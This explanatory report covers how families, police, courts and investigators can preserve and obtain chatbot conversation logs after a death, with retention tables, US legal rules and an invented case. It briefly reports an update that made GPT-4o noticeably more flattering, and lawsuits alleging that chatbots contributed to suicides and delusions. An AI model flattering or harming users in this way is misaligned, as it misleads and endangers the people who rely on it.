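# Access to chatbot conversation logs after a death, and what AI incident investigation needs from them

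## What a chatbot keeps about a conversation, and who asks for it after a death

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's messages and a chatbot's replies, with any technical data attached to them. When a chatbot may have played a part in a death, the log can be the best evidence of what the chatbot did. The company that stores the user's digital records, called the custodian, usually holds the only full copy. The person who died may be the user or someone the user killed. In either case, people who took no part in the conversation need to read the log, and their rights to do so differ a good deal.

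Lawsuits over such deaths are recent. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) described nine suits against OpenAI alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, contributed to suicides, delusions and, in one case, a homicide. Character Technologies, another chatbot company, faced several more. Government requests for chats have also increased. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 146 for January to June 2026. The company does not break these down by type of case, and many probably have nothing to do with a death.

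### The layers of a record

The chat a user sees on a phone is only part of the record of a conversation. The table lists the main layers of that record and who can ordinarily see each one, using ChatGPT as the example.

| Layer | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat history | Messages and replies | The user, on screen or in an export |
| Deleted chats | Chats that have left the user's view but that the company has not yet erased | The company |
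| Temporary chats | Conversations that stay out of the history unless the user saves them | The company, once the user has left the chat |
| Saved memory | Details from earlier chats that help to personalise replies | The user, in part |
| Timestamps and identifiers | When each message passed, and in which session | The company in full; an export may carry some |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how the company had configured it | The company in full |
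| System instructions | Text that the developer adds to the conversation | The company |
| Reasoning text | Working that some models write out before a reply | The company in full |
| Tool calls | Web searches, code and other actions, with their results | The user in part, the company in full |
| Safety flags | Results of automated checks for dangerous or forbidden use | The company |
| Human review notes | What staff concluded about a flagged chat | The company |
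| Account actions | Bans, appeals and referrals to police | The user learns of a ban; the company holds the file |

A living user can get the first layer easily. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export contains the chat history and "other relevant account data". The company sends notice to the email address or phone number on the account, and a user who starts the export from the ChatGPT settings must sign in to the same account to download it. A relative who can open the dead person's phone and email can therefore often read the saved chats. Whether the relative is permitted to do so depends on estate law and the company's terms.

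If the chats were on a work account, the employer may control the record. Users of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise versions can't export their chats themselves and must go to the workspace owner. Some employers can also see more than the user could. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for a limited time through a compliance tool.

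Deleting a chat can leave related records behind. The chat disappears from the user's screen at once, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that support staff cannot restore it, although the company may hold a copy for some weeks. Files that the user saved separately remain, as do saved memories, which ChatGPT stores apart from the chats. A family that finds an empty history may still find a few details from deleted conversations in the memory settings. Those details may not be a full account, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory summary as a high-level view that can leave things out.

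A log can also contain responses the user never saw. Google's Gemini generates three draft responses to each prompt and displays one by default. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, an export made with its Data Export tool includes all three. Someone who doesn't know this could mistake a draft that was never displayed for a reply the user saw.

What went into the model before it answered is harder to recover. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for finding out why AI systems fail, describes the system prompt (the system instructions in the table) as text that the developer supplies by default whenever someone uses its interface. The paper cites two cases in which a developer's changes altered a model's behavior. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up a contested political topic in unrelated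 conversations. The month before, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company could offer only a hypothesis about which of its changes was responsible. A transcript from either period would show the odd replies but not the reason for them. To look for the reason, an investigator needs the exact model version, the instructions in force at the time and a list of the company's recent changes.

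In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced another hidden input, "safety summaries". These are short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can draw on them in a later conversation even if memory is switched off. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so a note could still misstate what the user wrote. An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot answered as it did would have to ask for the notes as well as the chats.

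The remaining layers exist because the company looks for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI does not list the records that each step produces, but it presumably needs some to hear an appeal. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does name one such record. Its *How long do you store my data?* lists safety scores separately from the flagged chat, and the company may keep them for longer. Other companies may also hold some review records. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review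 Millions Of Private Chats*, that third-party firms read millions of conversations.

In February 2026 a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left eight victims dead and 27 people injured, according to *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI says it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025* (The Gentle Light), which summarises a CBC News report, states that OpenAI banned an account linked to the shooter after automated tools and human reviewers detected misuse, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. If this second-hand account is correct, the chats alone cannot show what the company noticed or why it did not call the police. Investigators would also need the flags, the review notes and the file on the ban.

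### Who asks, and why

Living users almost always get their own data when they ask for it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 such requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 534, or about one in 3,000. After a user dies, anyone else who wants the data has to show some other ground for asking.

The user's estate acts through a personal representative, either the executor named in a will or a court-appointed administrator. The representative may need the chats to settle practical affairs, to understand the death or to decide whether to sue. A victim's family mainly wants to know what the user wrote about the victim and whether the company had any warning.

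A parent who links ChatGPT accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and turn features off but has no access to the teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. When reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm, the parent may get a notification that briefly describes the type of concern but includes no transcript, and support staff cannot provide one either. OpenAI wrote these rules to protect living teenagers, and they do not address what a parent may obtain after a teenager's death.

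Police want to know whether someone committed a crime, whether anyone else took part and whether the danger continues. A coroner, an official who inquires into deaths, asks who died and how, but generally doesn't decide who should pay. Regulators mostly examine the company's overall conduct rather than a single case. PR Times, in *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of state attorneys general had served OpenAI with a broad subpoena. They wanted documents on advertising, user engagement, data handling and effects on minors and older people.

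Independent safety investigators work for a body separate from the company, the police and the litigants, and they look for causes and ways to prevent a recurrence rather than for someone to blame. They depend on the technical layers more than anyone else does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record model versions, configuration and changes to safeguards alongside the messages themselves.

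Journalists cannot compel a company to produce anything, so they rely on relatives, leaks and court files. Their access also matters for the public databases of AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases depend on published reports and voluntary submissions, and usually lack the logs that would show a cause.

An invented case shows how little these needs overlap. A woman talks to a chatbot most nights for four months. In the third month the company updates the model. Two weeks later an automated check flags one of her chats, and a reviewer reads it and closes the flag without action. In the fourth month she kills a neighbour and dies the same night.

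Her brother, as executor, asks for the saved chats and memories to understand her state of mind. The neighbour's husband needs the passages about his wife and, above all, the reviewer's note, since his claim may depend on what the company knew. Detectives want the account details and the chats from her last few days, to find out whether anyone helped her. The coroner needs the final messages with reliable times. A regulator asks how many similar flags the company closed that season, and might never read her chats. A safety investigator compares the replies from before and after the update. A de-identified log, with names and other identifying details removed, may be enough for that, though a reader could still work out whose it is. A reporter gets whatever one of the others passes on or a court makes public.

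### The legal terms

Most of these people need legal process, which is a legally enforceable formal demand. A subpoena orders its recipient to hand over documents or testify. Courts issue subpoenas. Lawyers in a case and some government agencies can also issue them under a court's authority or a statute, usually without first persuading a judge. The recipient may object. A search warrant is harder to get. In the United States, a judge signs one only on probable cause, which means good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

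Companies sort user data into non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment history, and content, which is what the user and the chatbot wrote. OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026) requires US authorities to provide at least a subpoena or its equivalent for non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent for content, with an exception for emergencies that risk death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests.

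Safety flags and review notes do not clearly fit either definition. OpenAI gives uploaded files and text as examples of content, and its policy is to provide only the data that the legal process specifies. An officer who asks for "the chats" may therefore not receive the flags and notes unless the request names them.

The request must also identify the account. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet-law centre, raised the possibility of a "reverse prompt warrant", which uses the text of a prompt to identify whoever typed it. It asked whether OpenAI can search across accounts for a given text, and how far back such a search can go.

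Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require evidence from the other. If the chatbot company is the defendant, the plaintiff can request the chats from it directly through discovery. If the company is not a party and only stores one side's chats, the other side has to serve it with a subpoena. OpenAI (2026) warns in its guidance on civil requests that it may object when a litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opponent.

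Evidence exchanged in discovery does not automatically become public. A protective order from the court limits who may see it and how they may use it, so lawyers and their experts might study a log for months without being allowed to show it to a newspaper or a safety investigator. Sealing applies later, when somebody files a document in court and the judge keeps it out of public view. Judges can also allow redaction, which hides only certain passages.

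CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the shooter's conversations made public in suits by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential. The News International reported that the judge ordered their release without most of the redactions.

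### The user's estate and the victim's estate

An estate is what a person leaves behind, including legal rights and claims. A dead user's estate takes over the user's legal position. If the user had a right to see the account, the personal representative can at least argue that the right passed to the estate.

The estate of someone whom the user killed has no such argument. The victim may have had no account with the company and no idea that the conversations existed. This estate inherits the victim's own legal claims, so it usually has to seek the log through a lawsuit. The user's representative may also want to keep private the passages that the victim's family most needs. After a killing within a family, the same relatives may have an interest in both estates.

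The victim's side may have trouble even identifying the user's account. OpenAI cautions civil litigants that it may be unable to find an account from a name, street address or phone number alone. If the victim was a stranger to the user, the victim's relatives may not know the right email address, though the user's own relatives often will.

Two lawsuits show how much plaintiffs' access to chat logs can differ. The plaintiffs in a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old ChatGPT user, based their allegations on a review of more than 270,000 logged messages, according to Astro Awani's *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*. In the other case, police say Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT, was killed by her son, and her estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over his full chats. Collins and colleagues reported that the publicly available chats included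 those in videos he had posted on YouTube.

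## Preserving the record before it is deleted

A right to read a conversation log is of little use once the company has erased it. The large chatbot companies tend to keep saved chats for months or until the user deletes them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI generally erase deleted chats within 30 days, and Google keeps temporary chats for only three days. A family can easily wait longer than 30 days for a court to appoint a personal representative.

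### How long each company keeps a chat

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then schedules it to be erased within 30 days. The exceptions are chats it has already separated from the account and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. It may also keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Both periods are maximums, so a family can't count on having the full 30 days to save a chat.

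xAI also removes deleted Grok conversations and Private Chats within 30 days, according to its May 2025 guidance (xAI, 2025). The deletion rule seems to have remained in place, since *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms, quotes it from xAI's May 2026 privacy policy.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months for saved chats, which the user can change to three months, 36 months or no limit. Temporary chats, and all chats if the user has turned off the "Keep activity" setting, stay with the account for 72 hours. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. These chats may be of limited use to a family, because Google disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers and might not be able to tell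 which ones came from the person who died.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for two years and its safety score for seven. Four years after a death, Anthropic could therefore still have the score for a chat it no longer holds.

Character.AI and Meta do not say how many days they keep conversations. Terms.Law, a site that reviews company terms, found no fixed schedule in Character.AI's policy of July 2026. Meta explains how to delete chats with its assistant but gives no deadline for removing them from its systems. According to ConductAtlas's summary of Meta's privacy policy, the company decides case by case how long to keep data. A family dealing with either company should assume that the logs could be deleted soon.

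The table gives the terms as they stood in late 2026, with the date of the relevant document where it has one.

| Company | Saved chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (late 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires | Employer sets the period on Enterprise; developer logs up to 30 days; zero retention for approved customers |
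| Anthropic (late 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | Within 30 days on business plans | Chats 2 years, safety scores 7 years | Developer traffic 30 days; zero retention by agreement, with limits for the strongest models |
| Google (13 October 2026) | 18 months by default | No deadline in the notice | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
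| Character.AI (1 July 2026) | No fixed period | No fixed period | None stated | No fixed period | None stated |
| Meta (late 2026) | No fixed period | No deadline given | Incognito Chat: no server log | No fixed period | None stated |
| xAI (5 May 2026; developer terms 10 October 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons | Developer traffic 30 days; zero retention available |

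Many chatbot apps run on a model that another company supplies through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The app's developer may hold the full history, while the supplier usually erases its own copy within 30 days, so a family should write to both. The supplier may not know the user's name, however. SpaceXSI's *Security*, from the developer documentation of the company formerly called xAI, recommends that developers label each end user with a scrambled code instead of an email address, and OpenAI has the same feature. The app's developer would have to provide that code before the supplier could find the user's messages.

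Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the supplier does not store prompts or replies. SpaceXSI warns that content deleted this way "can never be recovered or produced". However, OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it may then keep and review content that its systems flag.

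Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so the company has to keep requests for 30 days to examine them together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible businesses can now get zero retention temporarily, until they can move to a system that can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. OpenAI is testing a similar system that, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), sends the company only a narrow safety signal. If these systems spread, the business customer will more often be the only custodian with anything to preserve.

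Meta went further for consumers when it launched Incognito Chat in May 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it the first major AI product with no log of conversations on servers, as MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reported. If there is no log, a letter asking Meta to preserve it can't help. The user may still have copied or photographed a reply, as TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* points out, so the phone is the place to look.

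Companies can also erase data with little notice. In July 2026 a researcher found that xAI's coding assistant was uploading far more of its customers' files than it needed. Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised to delete all user data uploaded before then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). It isn't clear whether this included ordinary chats with Grok. A family relying on the published terms would have had no time to object.

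### What to do in the first days

The first step is to preserve the phone or computer. If the police are investigating, it is evidence and the family should leave it to them. Otherwise someone should keep it charged and make sure that nobody resets it, sells it or signs it out of its accounts. Flight mode protects it from being wiped remotely, although older chats may not load while it is offline. Keeping the device does not preserve the whole record, since OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* confirms that files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud and not on the computer.

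Relatives should also keep the dead person's email account and phone number active, because a company may send export notices or security codes there. People often close accounts when they settle someone's affairs, but relatives should leave the chatbot account open. Deleting a ChatGPT account starts the same 30-day process as deleting a chat, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

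If the device is unlocked and the chats are already on the screen, a relative can scroll through them slowly while filming with a second phone, keeping the account name and any dates visible. Nobody should type anything into the chatbot, because a new message would become part of the log and might change what the chatbot has stored about the user.

Signing in with the dead person's password carries legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when certain online services may disclose the contents of users' communications, also penalises people who access stored messages without authorization. A husband who knew his wife's password may feel that he had her permission, but the company's terms may forbid anyone else to use the account. Opening the app on an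 unlocked phone may raise the same problem, because it can fetch chats from the company's servers. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a grieving relative. A more realistic danger is that the other side in a lawsuit will accuse the relative of unlawful access or of tampering with the chats.

Most US states have adopted a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), that reduces this risk for personal representatives. A representative with authority over the dead person's phone counts as an authorised user of it under computer-crime laws. This protection starts only when the representative is appointed, so a relative who wants to sign in before then should ask a lawyer first.

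Once somebody has authority to use the account, the built-in export is usually the best copy to get. Exporting needs some care because the delete option may be close by. Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* shows that Character.AI puts "Export data" in the same small menu as "Delete account", and Meta also lists exporting information and deleting all chats together.

Whoever makes a copy should write down how they made it. A useful note might read: "Exported by Daniel Reyes on 9 March at 14:10 Pacific time, from his sister's laptop, already signed in; file saved to a new USB drive; original not opened." The note should also include the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, recalculating the hash will give a different code. The family can then lock the original away and read a duplicate.

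The most urgent step is to send the company a preservation letter, which asks it to stop deleting specified records. Anyone can send one without the account's password, including a victim's relative who has no right to see the chats, because the company can agree without showing them to anyone. The letter should give the account's email address, phone number and username, the relevant dates, and the reason the sender expects a legal claim. It should also ask the company to confirm in writing what it has preserved and when it did so.

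As with a police request, asking for "the chats" may not be enough. The letter should name deleted chats that have not yet been erased, temporary chats, safety flags, reviewers' notes, and the model version and instructions in use at the time. It helps to use the company's own terms. Google's notice lists "model thinking steps", chat summaries and interaction logs among the data it collects, and Character.AI's policy, as Terms.Law summarises it, includes a Chat ID and a Session ID.

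### When a company has to stop deleting

A preservation letter relies on a duty that US courts impose on parties to civil cases; the letter itself is not a court order. Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one, it must start a litigation hold, meaning it stops routinely deleting relevant records. After a widely reported killing, a chatbot company might expect to be sued without hearing from anyone. If someone dies at home and nobody has publicly linked the death to a chatbot, the company may know nothing until the letter arrives. The letter also establishes a date after which the company can't easily claim it didn't know.

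A chatbot company that does not expect to be a party to a lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve chats just because somebody asked. If a family plans to sue a doctor and wants the dead patient's chats as evidence, for example, their lawyer would probably need to get a subpoena or a court order quickly.

Relatives who expect to sue have the duty too. If they reset the phone, the company can complain to the court about them.

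Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic records. It applies only if the party should have preserved the records and lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and the other side cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the missing log. The severe penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even extreme carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the party.

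A family has no remedy under the rule if the company erased a chat on its normal schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. If the family has its own export, a judge may also decide that the export replaces the missing chat, although it could not replace a lost safety flag or reviewer's note. State courts, where many wrongful-death suits begin, have their own rules.

Police have a stronger tool. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to preserve the records it already has while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. The request needs no judge. It lasts 90 days, and the agency can renew it for another 90. It binds only the kinds of service that the Act covers, and lawyers can still argue about whether a chatbot is one. Families can't make this request themselves, but they can ask the detective on the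 case whether anyone has made it. (Britain has a separate preservation duty for some online services after a child's death.)

### The order that stopped ChatGPT's deletions

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", which went much further than any preservation letter would. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because ChatGPT could allegedly reproduce their articles. The order, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

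The publishers needed a fair sample of ChatGPT's replies to find out how often it repeats news articles. People who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them, so the judge was concerned that the remaining chats might be a biased sample. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the judge thought it too early to weigh the burden of the order against its value, and that a few days later she refused OpenAI's request to narrow it.

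The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most developers' use of OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, and appealed. It put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. Many users were alarmed to learn that their deleted chats still existed. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quoted one alarmed post with more than a million views. Willison, a software developer, expected some paying customers to leave for companies that the order did not bind.

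On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from listed accounts. Nobody received the stored chats automatically, and the publishers' demand for 20 million de-identified logs was a separate dispute.

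For most deaths, an order this broad would be hard to justify. The publishers could not know in advance which users' chats contained their articles, but after a death the family or the police can often identify one account. A hold on that account preserves nearly all of the evidence about what the chatbot told its user, and it doesn't stop millions of other people's chats from being deleted. OpenAI has already agreed to a hold that covers particular accounts and excludes whole regions, so it could hardly object that a hold on one account is technically impossible.

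But a safety investigator who compares replies from before and after a model update needs chats from many accounts, and some users will have deleted theirs. The judge's worry about bias applies here too. A temporary hold on flagged chats from the weeks around the update would be much narrower than the 2025 order and would probably keep the most useful material, but it would miss dangerous replies the company's systems had failed to flag.

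The order may also have saved some evidence by accident. In October 2025, when OpenAI last described the matter, it still held the set-aside data, which covered April to September 2025. The data presumably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still awaiting erasure in mid-May. If someone deleted chats during those months and later died, copies may survive. OpenAI says it will use the data only to meet legal obligations. A family's lawyer could argue that a subpoena creates such an obligation, and should at least ask the company to keep that person's chats when it deletes the rest.

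### Thirty days and the probate court

The invented case from the previous section shows how quickly the time to preserve chat records can run out. A woman kills her neighbour and dies the same night, which is day 0. Suppose she used ChatGPT, had deleted some chats about the neighbour 12 days earlier, and on the last night deleted several more and held one temporary chat. Her brother applies to become her personal representative, and the court appoints him on day 47.

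| Day | Nobody writes to the company | A lawyer writes on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | She deletes the first group of chats | She deletes the first group of chats |
| 0 | She deletes a second group and holds a temporary chat | She deletes a second group and holds a temporary chat |
| 4 | The brother is arranging the funeral | The letter names the account and asks for a hold |
| 6 | Deletion continues | The company confirms that it has stopped deletion |
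| 18 | The 30 days end for the first group | The company still has the first group |
| 30 | The 30 days end for the second group and the temporary chat | The company still has both |
| 47 | The court appoints the brother | The court appoints the brother |
| 49 | He asks for the log, and only the saved chats remain | He asks for the log, and everything that existed on day 6 remains |

The first group of chats is the most likely to show planning, and it has the least time left because the 30 days run from when she deleted the chats, not from her death. Even a letter sent on day 4 might be too late to save some of them, since the company can erase a chat before the 30 days are up. If she had used a temporary chat in Gemini, it could have been gone by day 3.

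Detectives could have protected the same records sooner with a request under section 2703(f). A request made on day 2 would last until day 92, or day 182 if renewed. But the only suspect is dead, so if the police decide that nobody else was involved, they may close the case and let the request lapse. Nobody has to tell the brother or the neighbour's husband if that happens, so each of them should send a letter even if the police have already made a request.

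On day 49 the chats still exist, but the letter does not entitle the brother to read them, so he has to persuade the company to give them to him.

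## Requesting the record as executor or next of kin

The brother in the invented case writes to the company on day 49. His sister's choices while she was alive will probably matter more to the outcome than his reasons for asking. Most US states would apply their own version of a model law, the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (RUFADAA, 2015), to his request. The act comes with official comments on what the drafters intended, but the examples in them concern email, stored photos and online bank statements, so applying the act to a conversation log takes some inference.

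### Who may ask

RUFADAA gives rights to fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to manage someone else's affairs. After a death, the fiduciary is usually the personal representative. Next of kin whom no court has appointed have no rights under the act unless the user named them through a tool the company provides.

A family may not need a full probate case to get the necessary authority. Under the act, it can use a small-estate affidavit, a sworn statement that many states allow instead of full probate when someone leaves little property. The act also covers special administrators, whom a court can appoint for a limited job, sometimes well before it decides who will run the estate. A family that mainly wants the chats should ask a probate lawyer about both options.

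RUFADAA applies whether or not the user left a will, and even if the user died before the state adopted it. The version in the user's home state applies, so a company in California has to answer an Ohio user's representative. The act does not cover work accounts, so it would not help the brother if his sister had used her employer's ChatGPT workspace.

A personal representative who gets the log also has a duty of confidentiality. The brother can't simply pass it to a reporter. He also can't freely give the neighbour's husband the passages about her, because the husband may be about to sue the estate, which the brother has a duty to protect. The husband has no rights under the act.

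### Whose instructions come first

The user's choice in an online tool ranks first. The act defines an online tool as a service, separate from the company's general terms, in which a user directs the company to disclose records to a chosen person or withhold them. If the user could change the choice at any time, it overrides even a will.

If the user made no such choice, the company must look to a will, trust, power of attorney or "other record". The last category is broad because it includes any retrievable electronic information. A signed letter giving the brother permission to read the chats would probably qualify, and a note on his sister's phone might. Relatives should look for such a record before assuming she left no instructions.

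Instructions of either kind override a contrary clause in the company's terms of service, unless the user agreed to that clause in a separate, deliberate step. Without any instructions, the terms apply, and they can limit or remove a representative's access. If the terms don't cover access, the act's default rules apply.

This order of priority can defeat the wishes of users who change their minds. If a man uses an online tool to deny everyone access, then signs a will two years later that lets his daughter read everything, the online setting still overrides the will. The Massachusetts Senate bill *An Act relative to access to a decedent's electronic mail accounts* (2025) would make the later instruction apply.

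### Content needs consent

RUFADAA requires a company to disclose the content of a user's communications only if the user consented or a court directs it to. The company must disclose other digital assets unless the user prohibited this or a court orders otherwise. Those assets include a "catalogue" of communications, which lists whom the user communicated with and when.

The commission's first version, from 2014, gave families more access. The Uniform Law Commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* explains that under it, a fiduciary with access to someone's paper mail could also have read their email, unless the person had forbidden it. Technology firms and privacy advocates opposed this in the state legislatures, and the commission negotiated the 2015 revision with them. The current default is therefore a compromise about email, reached years before families began asking for chatbot logs.

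For either kind of record, the representative must send a written request, the death certificate, and proof of appointment or a small-estate affidavit. States can require certified copies. A request for content also needs the will or other document that shows consent, unless the user gave it through an online tool. The company can then ask for more:

- a username, email address or other identifier for the account
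- evidence linking the account to the dead person
- for non-content records, a sworn statement that the estate reasonably needs them
- a court's finding on one of several points, such as whether the user consented or whether federal law permits disclosure.

Wanting to understand a death may not count as a need of the estate. Deciding whether the estate has a legal claim against the chatbot company is a better reason, because pursuing claims is part of a representative's job. If both reasons are true, the brother should cite the possible legal claim in his letter.

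The court order mentioned in the act is only a limited way around missing consent. If the company does not comply and the representative goes to court, an order directing compliance must include a finding that disclosure would not violate section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act. According to the commission's comments, that section requires the user's lawful consent to disclose messages the user sent. In 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* that personal representatives could give this consent for a dead user, but other courts may disagree.

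If a person died without leaving instructions, the Massachusetts bill would require a judge to grant their representative access unless the representative was acting in bad faith or federal law prohibited it. The uniform act instead requires the representative to persuade the judge that there is a reason to disclose.

### Which rule applies to a chatbot log

A transcript of someone's messages counts as content under RUFADAA only if the user sent or received the communication, the public can't readily access it, and the company holds it as a provider of certain communication or computing services to the public. The act's comments confirm that the drafters meant to cover only material that federal communications law protects.

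So if federal privacy law does not cover chatbots, a log is an ordinary digital asset rather than "content" under the act, and the company must disclose it by default. A broad reading of that law would therefore make it harder for the brother to see his sister's chats.

Several writers think federal law does cover chatbot conversations. Stanford CIS points out that courts have treated exchanges with a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the other party is a computer. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, also concludes that the Stored Communications Act probably protects chats held by companies such as OpenAI. RUFADAA's wording gives this view some support, since the services it lists include "computer-processing services", a fair description of what a chatbot company sells.

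The brother's lawyer could reply by comparing the chatbot company to a bank, one of the commission's own examples. A bank may release messages it exchanged with a dead customer because it was a party to them and the federal law does not apply to it. A chatbot company is also a party to the conversation. But the comparison is not very close, because a bank provides messaging only as part of banking, whereas exchanging messages is most of what a chatbot does.

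The table shows how the act would probably treat each part of the record on either reading, as inferred from its wording.

| Part of the record | If federal law covers chatbots | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Saved messages and replies | Consent or a court order | Disclosed by default |
| Dates and times of chats | Disclosed by default | Disclosed by default |
| Account and payment details | Disclosed by default | Disclosed by default |
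| Saved memories | Probably consent or a court order | Disclosed by default |
| Deleted chats the company still holds | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
| Temporary chats the user has left | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| Safety flags and review notes | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |

The brother should assume that the chats are content and look for evidence of consent. He should also separately request the dates, times and account details, which he can get without consent. The times alone might show that his sister's conversations grew longer after the model update, or that she was using the chatbot on the night she died.

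### What the company can refuse, and for how long

A company that agrees to disclose may choose to open the whole account to the representative, open only part of it, or provide a copy, and it may charge a reasonable fee. Under the act, a copy can include only what the user could have opened on the day the request arrived. Users can't open safety flags or reviewers' notes, so a representative probably can't get them through a copy.

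Deleted chats are a worse problem for the brother. Under RUFADAA, a company does not have to disclose anything the user deleted, even if it can recover it. The drafters assumed that people delete things they do not want a fiduciary to see. Even if a lawyer's early letter saved the chats the sister had deleted, the act gives the brother no right to them. The letter was still worth sending, because he or the neighbour's husband may be able to get the chats through a lawsuit.

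The company may also decline a request for selected chats if separating them from the rest would be an undue burden. The comments give the example of a request for all email "pertaining to financial matters". A request for every chat about the neighbour could be declined for the same reason. Asking for all chats between two dates is safer. In a dispute, the judge can order disclosure by date or read the material privately before deciding.

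The company has 60 days to comply after it receives all the required documents, although the model text lets each state choose another period. If the brother's request is complete on day 49, the company has until day 109. If it asks for proof that the account was his sister's and he doesn't provide it until day 75, the deadline becomes day 135.

If the company misses the deadline, the brother can ask a court to order disclosure, but the act sets no fine for being late. A company that complies in good faith is immune from liability, for example if the chats embarrass the dead person's family. A court order establishes the company's good faith, but without one it has to rely on its own judgment of what the act requires. Companies may therefore prefer to wait for an order, since waiting does them little harm and leaves the difficult decision to a judge.

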